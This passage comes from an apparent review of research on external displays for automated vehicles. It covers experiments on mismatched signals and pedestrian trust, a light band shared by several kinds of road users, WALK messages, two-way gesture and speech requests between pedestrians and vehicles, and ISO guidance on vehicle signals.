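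At that moment, however, people cannot check the display against the car's motion. In a virtual-reality experiment by Kaleefathullah and colleagues, participants repeatedly encountered vehicles with a light strip that lit up to show the vehicle would stop. At the 19th encounter, the strip lit up but the vehicle kept going. Many participants stepped into the road, and some collided with the vehicle.

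Lau, Wilbrink and Oehl (2024), in *Matching vs. Mismatching Signals of External Human-Machine Interface and Vehicle Kinematics*, found both a benefit and a danger in external displays. Their experiment used small and large automated vehicles in a virtual shared space. Each vehicle had no display, a static display that showed it was automated, or a dynamic display that also signalled yielding. When the vehicle yielded, people with the dynamic display started to cross earliest, trusted the vehicle more and felt safer.

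Lee and Domeyer report that three of the 31 participants crossed unsafely when a vehicle with the dynamic display did not yield. Nobody did so with the static display or no display. DLR's *Safe interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (2025), which appears to describe the same experiment, explains that participants used a hand controller to show when they would cross, so they did not have to step out.

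Most participants relied on the vehicle's motion when it conflicted with the display. With so few participants, the true share who would cross unsafely could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. The danger on a street would also depend on how often displays and motion conflicted.

The game of chicken gives a rough idea of how reliable a display has to be. With the losses used earlier, a pedestrian should go only if the odds that the car will wait are better than 49.5 to 1. Suppose the car's motion has made her 90% sure, which is odds of 9 to 1. Seeing the display must then raise those odds by a factor of 5.5. If the display lights up in 95% of the encounters where the car yields to her, it can light up in at most 17% of those where the car does not yield. If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as letting the car pass, that limit falls to about one in 600. A display that is usually right would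 therefore not persuade a careful pedestrian to cross, and it could endanger anyone who trusts it.

The best moment to switch on a display may also depend on who is crossing. *Deciding when to cross in front of an autonomous vehicle* (2024) found that an early signal may encourage children to start crossing well before a gradually slowing vehicle has stopped. When the signal came late, they tended to wait for it. The study treats the earlier start as riskier, while De Clercq and colleagues counted an earlier feeling of safety as a benefit. Both views are reasonable, because an early start saves time if the vehicle stops as signalled but leaves less room for error if it doesn't, and children may be slower to notice that it isn't stopping.

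### One light for three kinds of road user

*eHMI for All* tested whether the same display works for pedestrians, drivers and cyclists. Forty people took all three roles in virtual reality, with and without a cyan light band on every side of the automated vehicle. With the band, they felt safer, trusted the vehicle more and found the task less demanding in every role. Their average safety rating rose from 0.64 to 1.62 on a scale from −3 to +3.

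Their behaviour changed less consistently:

| Role | Situation | Time before entering the road or junction |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Crossing a two-lane road | No significant difference |
| Driver | Turning left where the law makes each vehicle wait for another | 13.8 s with the band, 15.1 s without |
| Cyclist | Riding straight on while the automated vehicle turns right | 20.2 s with the band, 18.8 s without |

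The drivers' result is direct evidence that a display can help with a deadlock, although it saved only 1.3 seconds. The cyclists had legal priority but took 1.4 seconds longer with the band, perhaps because they were looking at it. Lee and Domeyer summarise an online survey by Brill and colleagues (2024) that also found a smaller benefit for cyclists. Displays made pedestrians more willing to cross and more relaxed, whereas cyclists only felt more secure.

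*eHMI for All* concludes that one design can serve all three groups. Participants' ratings support this better than their behaviour does. Every automated vehicle they had to deal with yielded, so the experiment could not reveal the misplaced trust that Lau and colleagues found. It is also unclear how intuitive the light was. According to the paper, participants were not told what it meant, but the printed instructions explained that it would blink when the vehicle intended to let them cross. Some participants complained that the signal came too late to help them decide.

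### Whom a "walk" message is for

De Winter and Dodou report that experts advise against displaying instructions to pedestrians, because a message can reach someone it was not meant for and the vehicle displaying it does not control other traffic. Suppose an automated car stops for a woman at the kerb and displays the word WALK. A man on the opposite pavement can also read it, and if he obeys, he may be hit by an ordinary car approaching in the lane nearest him. The woman will face the same danger when she reaches that lane.

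Defenders of such messages point out that WALK tests well because people who know the language need no training. They also point out that traffic lights tell people when to walk, but a car cannot stop traffic in other lanes as a traffic light can.

Short texts can be ambiguous. In one experiment, people could not tell whether GO was an instruction to them or a statement of what the vehicle was about to do. A message that the car is stopping avoids giving an instruction, but it does not show whom the car is stopping for. Kaleefathullah and colleagues warn that a car could fail to detect one pedestrian while signalling that it will stop for another further along the road. The message would be accurate but could still mislead the pedestrian the car had missed. On a busy street, a display that never malfunctions could therefore still exceed the limit of one misleading signal in 600.

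Wilbrink and Oehl tried to solve this with augmented reality glasses, which add images to the wearer's view. Forty people in a virtual shared space faced automated vehicles approaching from both sides. They saw signals from the pulsing light band, simulated glasses, both or neither. The glasses showed the planned path of the vehicle relevant to the participant, with a white line where it would stop. People began crossing sooner and felt safer with either signal than with none, and the glasses worked better than the light band.

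The signal in the glasses was meant for the participant personally, but it also gave more information than the light, so the experiment can't show which of these made the difference. If the stopping line made the difference, pedestrians might not need glasses, because a car could project the line onto the road and each person could see whether the car would stop before reaching them. But a projected line might be hard to see in bright sunlight, and it would not show whether the car in the next lane was stopping.

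### Signals from pedestrians to vehicles

Displays carry messages only from the car to people outside it. The American family who waved a self-driving car on could not tell whether it had recognized their gesture. De Winter and Dodou describe a virtual-reality study by Epke and colleagues (2021) in which a car displayed the words "I SEE YOU" in response to a pedestrian's gesture. People could stop gesturing sooner because they knew the car had recognized the gesture.

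Clérigo, Schrapel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategies for Multimodal Bidirectional Interactions Between Pedestrians and AVs*, built a more complete exchange:

1. A pedestrian wearing an augmented-reality headset speaks or gestures to the vehicle.
2. The system works out what the pedestrian wants and sends the request to the vehicle.
3. The vehicle decides whether it can safely comply.
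4. The headset shows whether the vehicle has accepted or rejected the request.

The researchers first asked 124 people online to rate possible signals from 1 to 7. The clearest messages from the vehicle were an arrow showing where it was heading (5.73) and a warning that it was approaching (5.70). Among spoken requests, "Car, slow down" (5.27) and "Car, stop" (5.20) scored highest, and two-thirds of participants ranked "stop" first. "Car, go around that" scored only 4.30, and some people objected that it put pedestrians in charge of directing traffic. The best-rated gesture was the familiar raised palm for "stop" (5.87).

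Participants also chose a gesture to go with each of three spoken requests. Between 80% and 89% picked the one the researchers expected. But four people matched "go ahead" with the raised palm, possibly because, as one comment pointed out, "go ahead" could seem to invite another pedestrian to cross. Bystanders may therefore think a pedestrian's signal is meant for them, as they may with a WALK message. Clérigo and colleagues recommend that the system take no action, or ask for confirmation, if speech and gesture conflict.

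Running on a device the pedestrian carried, their prototype took 366 milliseconds to recognise a spoken request and got 7.0% of words wrong. Using a nearby server and a larger speech model cut the error rate to 2.9% but took 440 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about five metres in the shorter time and six in the longer, before it starts planning a response. The system is therefore better suited to negotiating with a slow or stationary vehicle than to preventing a collision. The researchers also demonstrated the whole exchange outdoors with an automated vehicle in Aveiro, Portugal.

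The study did not measure how people cross. Three-quarters of survey participants were aged 20 to 24, most were Portuguese, and the speech tests used computer-generated voices. Few pedestrians wear headsets, so a practical version would probably have to recognise gestures with the vehicle's own cameras.

"Go ahead" may be the most useful request for ending a deadlock, because the pedestrian is giving up a turn and has little reason to lie. "Stop" is harder to handle, because a vehicle that always obeyed it would give pedestrians the advantage Millard-Ball predicted, and they would not have to step into the road to get it. The vehicle would also need a rule for when two people ask for opposite things.

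### ISO guidance and the signals on real vehicles

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published two guidance documents on external displays, TR 23049:2018 and PAS 23735:2025. Lee and Domeyer summarise their main advice in three points:

- Displays should agree with the vehicle's motion.
- They should not advise other road users what to do, because no designer can anticipate every situation.
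- They should use as few messages as possible, and no more than three.

The documents leave open whether vehicles need displays. The experiments on mismatched signals strongly support the first point. The second means giving up some of the messages people understand most easily, but the case of the two pedestrians shows why that is worthwhile. There is less evidence for a limit of three messages, since the light-band experiments used only one or two.

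Vehicles on the road have used much simpler signals than concept cars, which have projected zebra crossings and displayed smiles to pedestrians. Tran and colleagues trace how Waymo's roof display developed up to 2025. In 2020 it showed identifiers that helped riders find their car. By 2023 it also had symbols about crossing pedestrians and messages warning cyclists that a door was about to open. Those uses alone may reach ISO's limit. Zoox, another robotaxi company, relied on coloured lights and ordinary indicators, while the Chinese companies Baidu and Pony.ai relied mainly on motion.

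Mercedes-Benz obtained approval for turquoise marker lights, which show that a car is driving itself but not whether it will yield. The lights could stop a police officer from assuming that an inattentive person behind the wheel is driving, but they are less likely to help someone at the kerb. In the experiment by Lau and colleagues, people crossed later with a static display than with one that signalled yielding. According to DLR, a static light made people more confident around buses but less confident around small cars.

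A status light also makes automated vehicles easy to recognise, which people need to do before they can exploit the vehicles' caution. National rules have still focused on status lights. Singapore requires automated vehicles to display distinctive lights showing that they are in automated mode, and China drafted a standard for similar lamps in 2023.
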